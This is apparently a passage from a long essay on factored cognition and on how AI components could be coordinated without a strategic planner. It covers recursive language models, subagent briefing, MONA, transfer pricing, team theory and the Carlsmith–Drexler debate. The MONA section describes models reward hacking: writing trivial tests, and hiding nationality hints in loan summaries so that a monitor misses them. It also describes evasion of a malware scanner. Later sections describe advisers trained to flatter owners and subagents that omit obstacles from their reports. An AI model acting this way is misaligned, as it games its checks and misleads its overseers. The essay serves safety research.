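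One mistake was to accept the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the characters as "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. Readers of the whole review could tell that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered over a text of up to 5,000 characters and the rebuttal had room for about 200. Under the middle rule in the table, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. A short brief makes this mistake likely, because a judge who sees only selected evidence cannot easily tell what was left out.

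The study shows that people with very little context can catch some bad steps in an argument, but it can't show how far this extends. The experts were Ought's own employees, the same person wrote both the claim and the argument, and they chose claims that a small tree could support well. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument. The results also didn't establish that deeper trees worked better than shallower ones, which factored cognition would need. And in every case, someone who had read the whole review chose the steps, so the judges checked a plan without having to produce one.

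### Do people divide thinking badly?

Some AI safety researchers think anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted the relay's result. They point to jobs where two people each have half the necessary knowledge. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who knew the law would write alone. Product designers and engineers have the same problem. These researchers say no general solution exists, though firms have long had strong reasons to find one.

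A related argument concerns engineering teams. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding overlaps. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, or to realise that the customer never needed the specification. On this view, replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project, because too many of the large entries in Simon's grid lie outside the blocks.

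The critics accept that many tasks divide well, as on an assembly line. But they object that factored cognition has to work all the way through, so a single sub-problem that nobody can split without losing a crucial consideration may ruin the result. They also worry that workers in a very large tree will pass up messages that seem urgent or persuasive, whether or not they are right, and that the most persuasive ones will tend to survive at each level. This could happen even if every worker were honest.

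Defenders reply that companies plainly outproduce individuals, partly by having different people work on different parts. One defender noted that among companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, sale value rises roughly in line with the number of employees. The critics answered that a hundred people also put in a hundred times the hours, and successful firms hire because they are successful. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. The relevant question for factored cognition is whether a group gets as much done when no member does a large part of the work.

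The evidence from companies seems to stop applying here, because employees generally know what their firm does, remember last month's decisions and can ask a colleague what a request is for. Companies are good evidence that several people can share a goal that one person couldn't reach, which is all the modest form of the reply to Carlsmith needs. They are poor evidence that workers could manage with three-line briefs, and even weaker evidence for the ambitious form, because they have owners and managers.

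Defenders also argue that copies of one model would avoid office politics because they would all want the same thing. But shared aims don't remove the need for information. Members of one shared house trusted each other, yet they spent hours each week negotiating what they could do during the pandemic. They ended most of these negotiations by charging a fixed price for each unit of infection risk a person took on, which let each member quickly see how much risk an outing posed to the others.

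A better argument for AI components is that developers can work out an elaborate method once for every copy to use, whereas a human organisation has to teach it to each employee. Even a leading critic accepted this difference and said researchers should test it on people. This difference would make good briefs much easier to use, though someone would still have to design them.

### Models that split their own problems

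Early language-model experiments gave mixed support to factored cognition. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. The model got 66% of the simplest ones right when its prompt included examples worked out step by step, and 15% when the examples gave only the answers. With three levels of nesting, these figures fell to 17% and 2%. On word problems with five possible answers, the model scored between 21% and 22% with or without worked steps, barely above guessing. The arithmetic examples showed how to split the problem, but the word problems needed steps that the examples left out, such as realising that distance equals speed multiplied by time. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so these scores are only of historical interest.

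More recent models can do much of the splitting themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which the top-level model never has to read its whole input. The system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model little more than the input's length, its opening and instructions for accessing parts of it. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls another model on each piece. Because the calls sit inside loops, a few lines can launch thousands of them. Their results go into further variables, and the top-level model sees only short extracts unless it requests more.

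In one test, each question came with 1,000 documents containing 6 to 11 million tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. GPT-5 could take in at most 272,000 tokens and failed completely on its own. It scored 91% as the top-level model in a recursive system, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls. A coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94%, so on this test it was enough not to read everything at once. Recursion mattered more on a test whose questions required comparing almost every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 on that test, the same coding agent scored 4.8, and the recursive system scored 58, or 76 when it could nest its calls three deep.

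These results show that a coordinator can direct work on material that it has mostly not read. It still has to choose a good way to divide the material, and Zhang and colleagues found that the first attempt at this had a large effect on the outcome. Their clearest evidence comes from LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems made of interdependent parts. They ran GPT-5.2 alone, then as a recursive system, then as a recursive system with written hints about how to break the problems up. The table shows the percentage solved:

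| | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, the recursive system did much worse than the model working alone until somebody told it how to split the problems. The workers were the same in both recursive runs, so they can't have caused the improvement.

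The training results suggested the same conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to work recursively, they concentrated on the top-level role, because answering a sub-call takes roughly the same skill as answering any other question. After training on about 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks, the model's scores rose by a median of 28%. The extra skill the system needed was mostly in dividing work and briefing others. But all these tests had fixed inputs and checkable answers, so they don't show what a model would need to know to divide up an open-ended goal.

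### How much should a brief contain?

Many agent systems now have a coordinator, usually called an orchestrator, that writes prompts for subagents. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a subagent receives only the prompt, works in a separate context, and returns only its result. The coordinator doesn't have to read every detail of the work, but neither side sees anything the other leaves out of the prompt or the result. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a strict form of this, where a model working on a sub-problem can read only the text of that sub-problem and returns only its answer.

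How much context to pass on is partly an empirical question. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three kinds of brief on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Subagents that received only an instruction did badly because they lacked details from earlier steps. Those that received the coordinator's entire history also did worse, because irrelevant material got in the way. Subagents did best when the coordinator selected and condensed the relevant history for each one. Fifty tasks is a small sample, but the result is plausible. Selecting the right history also makes the coordinator's job harder, because it has to understand both the history and the subtask.

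*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project to turn results in tensor network theory, a branch of mathematical physics, into computer-checked proofs. A coordinator with an overview chooses each subagent's instructions, files, background notes and model. The notes might list statements already known to be false, with counterexamples, or pass on useful results from an earlier subagent. The relay players needed notes like these. The coordinator picks out the ones that bear on the next job, so the subagent doesn't have to read everything.

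*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tested teams of specialised agents on office workflows and found that delegation was a major source of errors. Some coordinators never called the specialist they needed, and others left necessary information out of their requests. One asked for a quality check on a branch of a software project before creating the branch, and didn't repeat the request afterwards.

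Information also gets lost when workers report back. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a coordinator asked a subagent to fetch economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's rules blocked automated access, but the subagent didn't mention this, and the coordinator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. In another case, a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the coordinator thought the date was 2022 and dismissed the answer. A coordinator has to ask components to report obstacles as well as results, and has to know when to trust a component over its own opinion.

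Other findings suggest that it is sometimes better to keep work with an agent that already has the context than to brief a new one. The instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, require every subagent's prompt to be self-contained, but they also tell the coordinator to return to an existing subagent if it already has the relevant context. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) represents a task as a graph of which steps depend on which. Subagents tended to help when few links joined the parts, and a single agent often did better when the steps were tightly coupled. Adding more subagents or more layers of delegation didn't reliably help. This is another example of Simon's near-decomposability, and it limits how far a builder can narrow the components by dividing the work more finely.

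### Putting the foresight in the approver

So far the narrowness has come from what a component can see. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead limit how far ahead training teaches a component to look. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from reinforcement learning, which normally counts later rewards as well as immediate ones in favour of an action. An agent trained this way may learn an early step that looks harmless but sets up a high reward that its designers didn't intend. Under MONA, the agent learns to maximise only

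immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate before anyone sees the outcome. The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, however little of the problem they covered, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests followed by bad code. With MONA, it got lower measured rewards but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

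In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten version. The researchers designed the task so that the correct decision depended entirely on nationality, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

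MONA removed the reward for using the agent's knowledge in a scheme across several steps. It didn't withhold any knowledge, since both methods used the same model with the same general knowledge. This is one of the few ways to act on Carlsmith's condition that a strategically aware planner must use its strategic model in planning, without making a component ignorant. But an agent could still exploit a flaw in the reward for a single step, mislead the overseer about an action's likely effects, or pursue a scheme because of something it learned elsewhere.

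The overseer has to supply the foresight that the agent is not trained to have. In a simple grid world where an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's approval signal. Good behaviour was still possible when the overseer's foresight was quite poor, but as the noise grew, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. In the loan task, they also replaced the overseer's judgement with a measurement. A fixed copy of the model made the lending decision, and the result was used as approval. The hidden hints about nationality came back. Approval has to depend on whether a step seems sensible to the overseer, not on how well it turned out.

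This rules out some very good strategies along with the bad ones. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol at first looked like a blunder to expert players, so a human approver would probably have discouraged it. For this reason Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people might be unable to follow, and didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

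The MONA paper also discusses an agent that learns to make money through a computer and discovers ransomware. If developers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train it against a scanner for malicious code, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. Under MONA, later profits would give it no incentive to do this, and it would have none unless the overseer approved of the steps leading there. If a legitimate business were run this way, the overseer would need a strategic model to judge whether taking a loan, cutting prices or agreeing to a regulator's conditions would improve the company's prospects. The agent could take each of these steps without such a model.

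## What a coordinator has to know

The overseer in MONA had to judge whether each step made the whole task more likely to succeed. A coordinator makes similar judgements whenever it sets a rule, a price or a budget for the other parts of a system. Sometimes it can do this well with very little knowledge, and sometimes it needs a model of people outside the system. A firm with two departments can illustrate both cases.

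### Two departments and an internal price

Suppose a firm makes a product for £2 a unit and sells 10 − p units a day when it charges p pounds. Its daily profit is (p − 2)(10 − p), which is highest at a price of £6. The firm then sells four units and makes £16 in profit.

Suppose a supply department makes the product and sells it to a sales department at an internal price of t pounds, and each department maximises its own profit. The sales department treats t as its cost, so it charges customers (10 + t)/2 and orders (10 − t)/2 units. If the supply department can predict this, it will set t at 6, which maximises its profit of (t − 2)(10 − t)/2. The retail price rises to £8 and sales fall to two units. The supply department earns £8 and the sales department £4, so the firm makes £12 instead of £16, although neither department could have done better for itself.

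Economists call this double marginalisation, because each department adds its own profit margin to the price. Spengler (1950), in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy*, was among the first to describe it, using separate firms in a supply chain. Hirshleifer (1956), in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing*, worked out that a single firm should transfer goods between departments at the market price if they have an outside market, and otherwise at marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. With an internal price of £2, the sales department faces the same problem as the whole firm, so it charges £6 and the firm earns £16 again.

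Head office can apply this rule without knowing anything about demand. The sales department has to know it, but the rule still works if demand rises. If the firm could sell 14 − p units, for example, the sales department would raise its price to £8 and the firm would earn £36. If head office had fixed the retail price at £6 instead, the firm would have earned £32. So far the ambitious form of the reply to Carlsmith looks quite strong, because the firm earns as much as it could and nobody in it holds a strategic model.

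The rule is harder to apply in a real firm. The supply department now makes no profit, so if its manager's bonus depends on profit, the manager has a reason to overstate the cost. Head office often can't work out the cost of a single product. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* adds that a multinational may prefer a different internal price because tax rates differ between countries. Hirshleifer also limited the rule to cases where the departments' costs and sales don't affect each other, and to short-term decisions that leave the firm's capacity unchanged.

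### A rival and an investment

Suppose a rival starts to sell a similar product for £r, and the firm sells 4 − p + r units. If the rival charges £6, the firm's demand is 10 − p, as before. The rival has the same unit cost and its demand has the same form, so £6 is its best price too. If the firm keeps transferring goods at cost, it still earns £16.

But head office can now do better by setting the internal price at £5, if the rival knows about it. The sales department will charge £8, because it treats each unit as costing £5, and the rival's best reply is to raise its price to £7. The firm sells three units, which really cost £2 each, and earns £18. A high internal price was a mistake when the firm had the market to itself, but it is useful against this rival because it commits the sales department to a high price, which makes it worthwhile for the rival to charge more too.

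The table shows the firm's daily profit in pounds under two fixed rules, and the most it could earn:

| Situation | Retail price fixed at £6 | Goods transferred at cost | Most the firm could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demand and cost | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Demand rises to 14 − p | 32 | 36 | 36 |
| Unit cost rises to £4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| A rival responds to the firm's price | 16 | 16 | 18 |

To find the internal price of £5, head office has to know demand and the rival's costs, and predict how the rival will respond. It also has to know whether the rival will learn the internal price and believe that the firm will stick to it, because the advantage disappears if the rival can't tell what the price is. This reasoning about its influence over another firm is part of a strategic model.

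Choosing between investments can require the same kind of knowledge. Suppose the firm can afford either a machine that cuts the unit cost to £1 or an advertising campaign that adds one unit to sales at every price. Without a rival, each would raise the daily profit to £20.25, so a rule that picks the higher return could not choose between them. With the rival, and with goods still transferred at cost, the profit would be about £18.80 with the machine and about £21.80 with the campaign. This is because the machine leads the sales department to cut its price, and the rival then cuts its own, while the campaign leads both to raise their prices.

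This assumes that the campaign attracts people who would otherwise have bought from neither firm. If it takes its extra customers from the rival, it earns exactly as much as the machine. A coordinator that knew only the two projects' costs and present returns would miss all of this.

### Rules chosen in advance

The two departments wanted different things. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory for the simpler case where everyone wants the same result but each person knows different things and makes different decisions. The problem is to choose a rule for every member before any of them sees their private information. Each rule specifies the member's action for each thing they might see, and together the rules should give the best result on average.

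Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, works through an example in which each member's rule reduces to one number. In a version with invented figures, one manager at a furniture firm controls the timber and another controls the leather. A chair needs one unit of each and is worth £100. Either manager can instead sell a unit elsewhere for £25. Each manager's daily delivery is equally likely to be any amount from zero to ten units, and neither knows what the other has received.

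Arrow proves that the best rule has the form "send up to y units to the chair workshop and sell the rest", with the same y for everyone. To find y, consider raising it slightly. The extra material makes extra chairs only if both managers have more than y units, which happens with probability (1 − y/10)². The cost is the £25 that each manager gives up on each extra unit, but only on days when that manager has more than y, which happens with probability 1 − y/10. The gain and the cost balance when

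100 × (1 − y/10)² = 2 × 25 × (1 − y/10),

so y is 5. This rule earns an average of about £354 a day. The firm would earn £333 if both managers sent everything to the workshop, £250 if they sold everything, and £417 if each could see the other's delivery.

The managers can follow this rule without knowing how the ceiling of five was calculated, and neither needs to know that the other exists. But whoever calculated it had to know how likely each size of delivery was and what chairs, timber and leather were worth. If a shortage limited leather deliveries to at most five units, the best ceiling would fall to about three, and someone would have to notice the shortage and recalculate it. In a version Arrow describes, the managers send a central office some information about their deliveries and the office sends back an updated ceiling.

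The members of a team can sometimes get nearly the best result with very little communication. Groves and Radner's *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972) studies a resource manager who divides a scarce input among several enterprises. The manager announces a price, each enterprise replies with the amount it would want at that price, and then everyone decides. Under their assumptions, this single exchange works as well as sending the manager full details of every enterprise's production. As the number of enterprises grows, the percentage lost compared with everyone knowing everything falls towards zero. The proof relies on a particular form for the production functions, though Groves and Radner say that approximate versions hold for others.

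They suggest imagining the managers as computers that an engineer programs to serve the whole system. This suits AI components quite well, since a builder needn't give each of them its own profit to maximise. But the managers don't control the total supply of the input. The resource manager divides whatever arrives and never has to decide whether the team should get more.

### A coordinator that never sees the private information

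Arrow's managers decide once, but in a company each decision changes what people see next and what they have to decide. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a method for teams that act repeatedly. Each member has private observations and a private memory, and everyone can read a shared memory. The method uses an imaginary coordinator that reads only the shared memory and sends each member a "prescription", a rule that assigns an action to each thing the member might privately know. A buyer might receive the prescription "if the supplier seems short of cash, offer £4, and otherwise offer £5". The coordinator doesn't find out which case applied unless that information later reaches the shared memory.

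This makes it easier to search for good rules. Suppose two members each see one shared yes-or-no fact and one private one, and each chooses between two actions. Each member has four possible combinations of facts to plan for, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules per member and 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator already knows the shared fact, so it only has to consider four rules per member for each value of that fact. That leaves 16 pairs to compare for each value, or 32 in total.

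When the team acts repeatedly, the coordinator has to keep track of more. Nayyar and colleagues show that it can choose the best prescriptions if it knows the probability, given the shared memory, of each combination of world state and members' private memories. It can forget everything else about the past. But if the world has ten possible states and five members each remember ten yes-or-no facts, the coordinator has to assign probabilities to about 11 quadrillion combinations. Keeping information private makes each member's job narrower, but the coordinator then has to reason about what all of them might know.

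No component has to act as the coordinator, which *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) calls a "virtual coordinator". Every member can read the shared memory, so each could do the coordinator's calculation and reach the same prescriptions. Alternatively, a designer could work out all the rules before the team starts. If the members share nothing, the coordinator's probabilities don't depend on anything that happens during the work, and each member follows a fixed rule. The absence of a coordinator therefore doesn't show that a composite system has no strategic picture, because every component might hold a copy of it, or the designer might have used one to write the rules.

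Nayyar and colleagues prove that these probabilities are enough for the best decisions, but not that every good coordinator must calculate them. In the first pricing example, head office made the best possible decision without any beliefs about demand. They also assume that someone can list every possible state in advance and knows how each leads to the next, which is rarely true of an open-ended goal. Whether the coordinator's beliefs amount to a strategic model depends on what the states describe. For a team that restocks warehouses, the state might be little more than the stock in each one, but for a company facing a rival it would include the rival's plans.

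### Does good control require a model?

An older theorem seems to supply the missing proof that a model is necessary. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a regulator, meaning anything that responds to a system to keep the outcome steady. They measure steadiness by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied.

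Their proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system in a way that leads to outcome A and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome B. If it always chose whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would be less varied, so the regulator isn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing any worse. The simplest optimal regulator then has exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because a fixed mapping determines its action from the system's state.

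This is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby themselves say that other regulators may do equally well without being models, although these will be more complicated than necessary. In a 2021 blog post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the researcher John Wentworth points out that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state directly. Under the paper's definition, a device that merely copied the state would count as a model of it. So would a head office that always transferred goods at cost, since responding the same way to every level of demand is also a fixed mapping, even though nobody would learn anything about demand by examining the office.

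Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator but uses a different meaning of "model". They show that if something keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. These beliefs may be trivial. An observer could describe a working doorstop as having the unchanging belief that the door is somewhere acceptable and will stay there. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with every clue, and describing them explains how the detective solves the case. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designing a regulator has to start with building a model.

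Wentworth's post does identify conditions under which a regulator must store a real model. The regulator receives some information early and must choose what to remember before it learns which decision it will face. Suppose two early observations imply different probabilities for the state of the world, and that difference changes the best choice in at least one possible later decision. A regulator that always decides optimally must then remember which of the two it saw. If every such pair of observations affects some possible decision in this way, an optimal regulator that remembers as little as it can stores exactly the probabilities for the state of the world.

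Open-ended goals fit the condition about later decisions fairly well. A company that learns today that a rival is short of cash may use the fact next year to decide on a price, a merger or a lawsuit, and it doesn't yet know which. But no real coordinator decides optimally or stores the bare minimum, and one that only ever faces a few kinds of decision can forget most of what it learns. The argument makes it likely that a coordinator facing many unforeseen decisions will need a broad model, though it doesn't prove that the coordinator of any particular business needs one. A later theorem gives a similar result for agents that can handle many goals.

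### Where a project model becomes a strategic model

A coordinator can share out scarce resources with only a project model. Suppose the original firm, without a rival, can make only four units a day and has a second sales department in another region, where demand is 8 − p. At an internal price of t, the two departments together order 9 − t units. If head office transfers goods at cost, they order seven. Head office can raise the internal price until orders fall to four, which happens at £5, without knowing the demand in either region. It can also answer a small version of Carlsmith's question about having more resources. Since the departments will pay £5 for something that costs £2 to make, a little more capacity would be worth about £3 a unit.

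That figure depends only on what the departments want to sell today. An open-ended goal also makes the firm decide how much to keep for purposes that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the firm has £10,000 and can buy a machine that will return £13,000 over two years. If the only alternative is to leave the money in the bank without interest, a project model will favour the machine. But a competitor's shop might come up for sale next year for £10,000, and it would be worth £30,000 to the firm. If the chance of this is one in four, keeping the money is worth an average of

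0.75 × £10,000 + 0.25 × £30,000 = £15,000.

Keeping the money is the better choice whenever the chance is above 15%.

Someone could add the shop to the project model as a possible purchase with a probability attached, and the coordinator could then compare the two options without understanding anything about power. The model becomes strategic when the coordinator has to think of such possibilities itself, because it then values money by what the firm could do with it in situations outside the plan. It would have to value a supplier's goodwill or a planning permission the same way. It could then also compare ways of getting more money or goodwill, and these may be better than anything on the original list of tasks.

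### When the step fails

A bounded budget can prevent this step from one kind of model to the other. If the owner gives the coordinator £10,000 for the year and takes back whatever is left, the coordinator gains nothing by saving the money for the shop, so it only has to rank the projects in front of it. The owner would have to limit more than cash, though, because the coordinator could still build up goodwill or contracts that carried over to the next year. The limit also weakens if next year's budget depends on how pleased the owner is with this year's results, because the owner's opinion then becomes a resource worth investing in.

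A stable environment can also make a strategic model unnecessary. Suppose the firm has many years of records, and shops came up for sale about as often then as they do now. Someone could use the records to calculate that tying up £10,000 costs about £5,000 in missed opportunities, and charge every project that amount. The machine gains only £3,000, so the coordinator would reject it without knowing why cash was valuable. The charge serves the same purpose as the door values in Dietterich's maze, and it is reliable only while the records still apply.

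An owner might also reasonably accept a worse result in exchange for a coordinator that never plans beyond its list of projects. In the example, a coordinator that always bought the machine would make £2,000 less on average than one that thought of the shop. Carlsmith argued that strategic awareness is useful, so it matters how large this loss is in practice, which invented numbers can't show. Competition probably makes the loss larger, because a rival that kept its cash could buy the shop instead.

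Working out what more money or influence would allow is hardest to avoid when resources carry over from one period to the next, new kinds of situation keep arising, and nobody outside the coordinator puts a value on keeping options open. Under these conditions, the firm can do well only if someone or something does this job. Dividing the work into narrower subtasks doesn't remove the job, though it can move it from the coordinator to a designer or an overseer.

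Even then, the coordinator wouldn't necessarily have full strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. It could model what money would do for the firm and still, like the program that schedules the school, have no representation of itself. Being switched off starts to matter when the coordinator's plans depend on its own future work. If a five-year plan relies on the same coordinator to revise it every quarter, replacing the coordinator in the second year could make the plan fail, and a sufficiently accurate model would include that risk. A builder can reduce the dependence by requiring plans that any competent successor could take over.

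## Choosing the coordinator: a fixed procedure, a market, a person or an AI planner

Even if any competent successor could take over a plan, someone or something still has to revise it every quarter. A builder can assign this job to a written procedure, a market among the components, a person, an AI planner, or some mixture of these. If the goal requires a strategic model, the choice of coordinator largely determines who or what holds that model and whether the holder can also act on it.

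### A fixed procedure

Suppose a retailer's coordinator is a page of rules, and one rule is to keep three months of costs in cash before spending money on anything new. The retailer spends £20,000 a month, so it sets aside £60,000. The designer chose three months because the bank took about that long to approve a loan, and the retailer would have to cover its costs until the money arrived. Choosing that number took a little strategic reasoning about money and the lender's behaviour, but the procedure contains only the number.

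Anyone can read a procedure like this and work out in advance what it will do with a given set of accounts. It can't form its own plans or bargain with the components it directs. The designer had the strategic model, so nothing in the running system needs one, even if the designer left years ago. Of all the coordinators, a fixed procedure comes closest to the ambitious form of the reply to Carlsmith.

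The weakness of a fixed procedure is that it goes out of date. If the bank starts taking five months to approve loans, the rule still sets aside three months of costs, and the retailer finds out in the next bad spell, when its cash runs out two months before the loan arrives. A designer can record the reason for each rule and a condition for reviewing it, such as a change in how long loans take, but those conditions can only cover changes the designer thought of. Whoever reviews the rule also needs the kind of model that the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

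Rivals can also learn a fixed procedure and exploit it. In the pricing example, the high internal price helped the firm because its rival could predict it, but predictability can also hurt. Suppose the retailer's procedure matches any competitor's price, and a competitor with five speakers left in stock advertises them at £30. If both shops paid £40 for each speaker, the competitor loses £50 on its five, while the retailer loses £2,000 if it sells 200 before anyone intervenes.

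### A market

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek used tin to explain how prices coordinate people who know different things. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and buyers have a reason to use less of it without needing to know which of the two happened. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and that no central planner could collect it in time to use it.

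A builder can apply this idea by advertising each subtask and letting components bid for it. A component that has already read the supplier's contracts can bid low because it has less work left to do, and the buyer doesn't need to know why the bid is low.

The rules of the auction affect how much each component has to know. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, a component has to guess the other bids so that it can bid just below them. In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid, so a component whose costs are £4 does best by bidding £4, whatever the others do. If the lowest rival bid is £5, it wins and makes £1, and no other bid would earn it more. If the lowest rival bid is £3, it could win only by bidding below £3, and it would then lose £1. The bidders can be quite narrow because whoever designed the auction did the strategic reasoning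 for them.

The design fails if bidders cooperate. If two components have costs of £4 and £5, the buyer normally pays £5. If the second agrees to bid £20, the buyer pays £20 and the pair's combined profit rises from £1 to £16.

Hayek described his dispute with central planners as being about who should plan, one authority or many separate people, not whether anyone should. A market therefore spreads the strategic model among its participants. This works in an economy, where people and firms know a good deal about their own prospects. It works less well among narrow components, because prices can only reflect information that some participant has. If no component has information suggesting that a rival shop is about to close, no price will change in advance.

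Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. Inside a firm, a worker usually moves from one department to another because a manager told him to, not because relative prices changed. Coase answered that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. When the work lies in the future, they often can't yet say exactly what they will want, so it is cheaper to sign one broad contract with an employee and decide the details later. A firm should grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

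Suppose a retailer can either contract out a subtask, which costs £3 for describing it, comparing bids and checking the result, or coordinate it internally, which costs 2n pence for the nth subtask. It should keep 150 subtasks in-house and buy the rest. If AI systems cut the cost of contracting to £1, it should keep only 50. But if they also cut the internal cost to half a penny times n, it should keep 200, more than it did at the start. Cheap AI agents could therefore lead to more markets or to more planning, depending on which cost falls faster. Planning is probably better suited to open-ended goals, because much of the work is hard to specify before it begins.

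If components keep what they earn, a market also rewards planning about money and influence, which the builder may not want. Money accumulates with the components that use it best, and one that bids below its costs for a while to drive the others out will outgrow one that treats each subtask separately. The builder can prevent this by resetting every component's balance when its subtask ends, but then, as with any bounded budget, someone outside the market has to do the investing.

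### A person who chooses among AI-made options

If the outsider is a person, that person can hold part of the strategic model. Drexler thinks competition gives companies and governments little reason to take strategic decisions away from people, because speed matters less in strategy than in tactics. Missile guidance and financial trading reward the fastest response, so AI systems tend to take over. A strategic plan guides actions over months or years, so choosing it well matters more than choosing it quickly. A strategy that people choose slowly can still include very fast responses. For example, American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for immediate retaliation.

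Drexler adds that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options. They would then gain little by handing over the final choice, while the harm from a bad choice grows with the stakes. When time is short, a decision-maker could scan a list of good options and choose on instinct. Drexler expects surprises that require faster strategic rethinking than this to be rare. He also expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, perhaps because more powerful people no longer trust them.

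This arrangement depends on the adviser describing its options honestly, but training can teach it to mislead. Suppose a plan would earn a retailer £100,000, and the owner would adopt it 40% of the time after a plain description and 80% of the time after a flattering one. If training rewards the adviser for what the retailer actually earns, the plain description is worth £40,000 on average and the flattering one £80,000, so the adviser learns to flatter. This training would even favour a £70,000 plan that the owner adopts 90% of the time over a plain description of the better plan.

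Drexler proposes rewarding the adviser for the result a plan would have if the client adopted it. Both descriptions then score £100,000, so the adviser gains nothing from persuasion. The adviser can also present several options with different costs, benefits and risks, and let the client decide how much each of these matters.

The proposal needs care in practice because a developer sees the results only of plans that clients adopt. Suppose a plan earns £100,000 in a boom and £20,000 in a slump, which are equally likely. If the owner always adopts it, the average result is £60,000. If the adviser talks the owner out of it in every slump, the average among adopted plans rises to £100,000, even though the owner forgoes £20,000 each time. The developer therefore has to estimate how a plan would do if clients always adopted it. Drexler also concedes that competition could undo the arrangement.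 If developers succeed by selling the most popular advice, they will tend to produce appealing advice whether or not it is good.

Carlsmith is less confident that people will stay involved, because they may hold up the work as AI systems get faster. How much delay they cause depends on how often they have to decide. Suppose the retailer's owner makes four strategic decisions a year and takes a day over each. Waiting for those decisions takes about 1% of the year. If AI components could do a year's work in a week but still needed the four decisions, the four days of waiting would be 36% of the total time.

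Drexler's argument holds where the outside world sets the pace of strategy. The retailer can't make a lease expire sooner, and customers take time to notice a new shop. A firm that mostly sells software to other firms' AI systems has fewer limits of this kind, and might face strategic decisions as often as it now faces tactical ones.

A human coordinator might also become unnecessary. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argues that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice or on how another AI system carries it out. He expects the remaining systems to merge into one that both decides and acts, possibly with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

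Defenders of Drexler's model reply that keeping a person as coordinator gives up little if AI advisers do most of the thinking. They compare the person to a driver who almost always follows a navigation app's directions but still notices when a road is closed. Sceptics answer that this makes the AI system the chief executive and the person a board of directors that can stop it. The defenders accept the comparison and say that boards have a good deal of control over chief executives.

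Boards have some control, partly because they also hear from auditors, shareholders and the press. An owner who learns about the company only from the adviser is in a much weaker position. A builder who wants the person's choice to matter should therefore give that person at least one source of information that the adviser doesn't produce.

### A single AI planner

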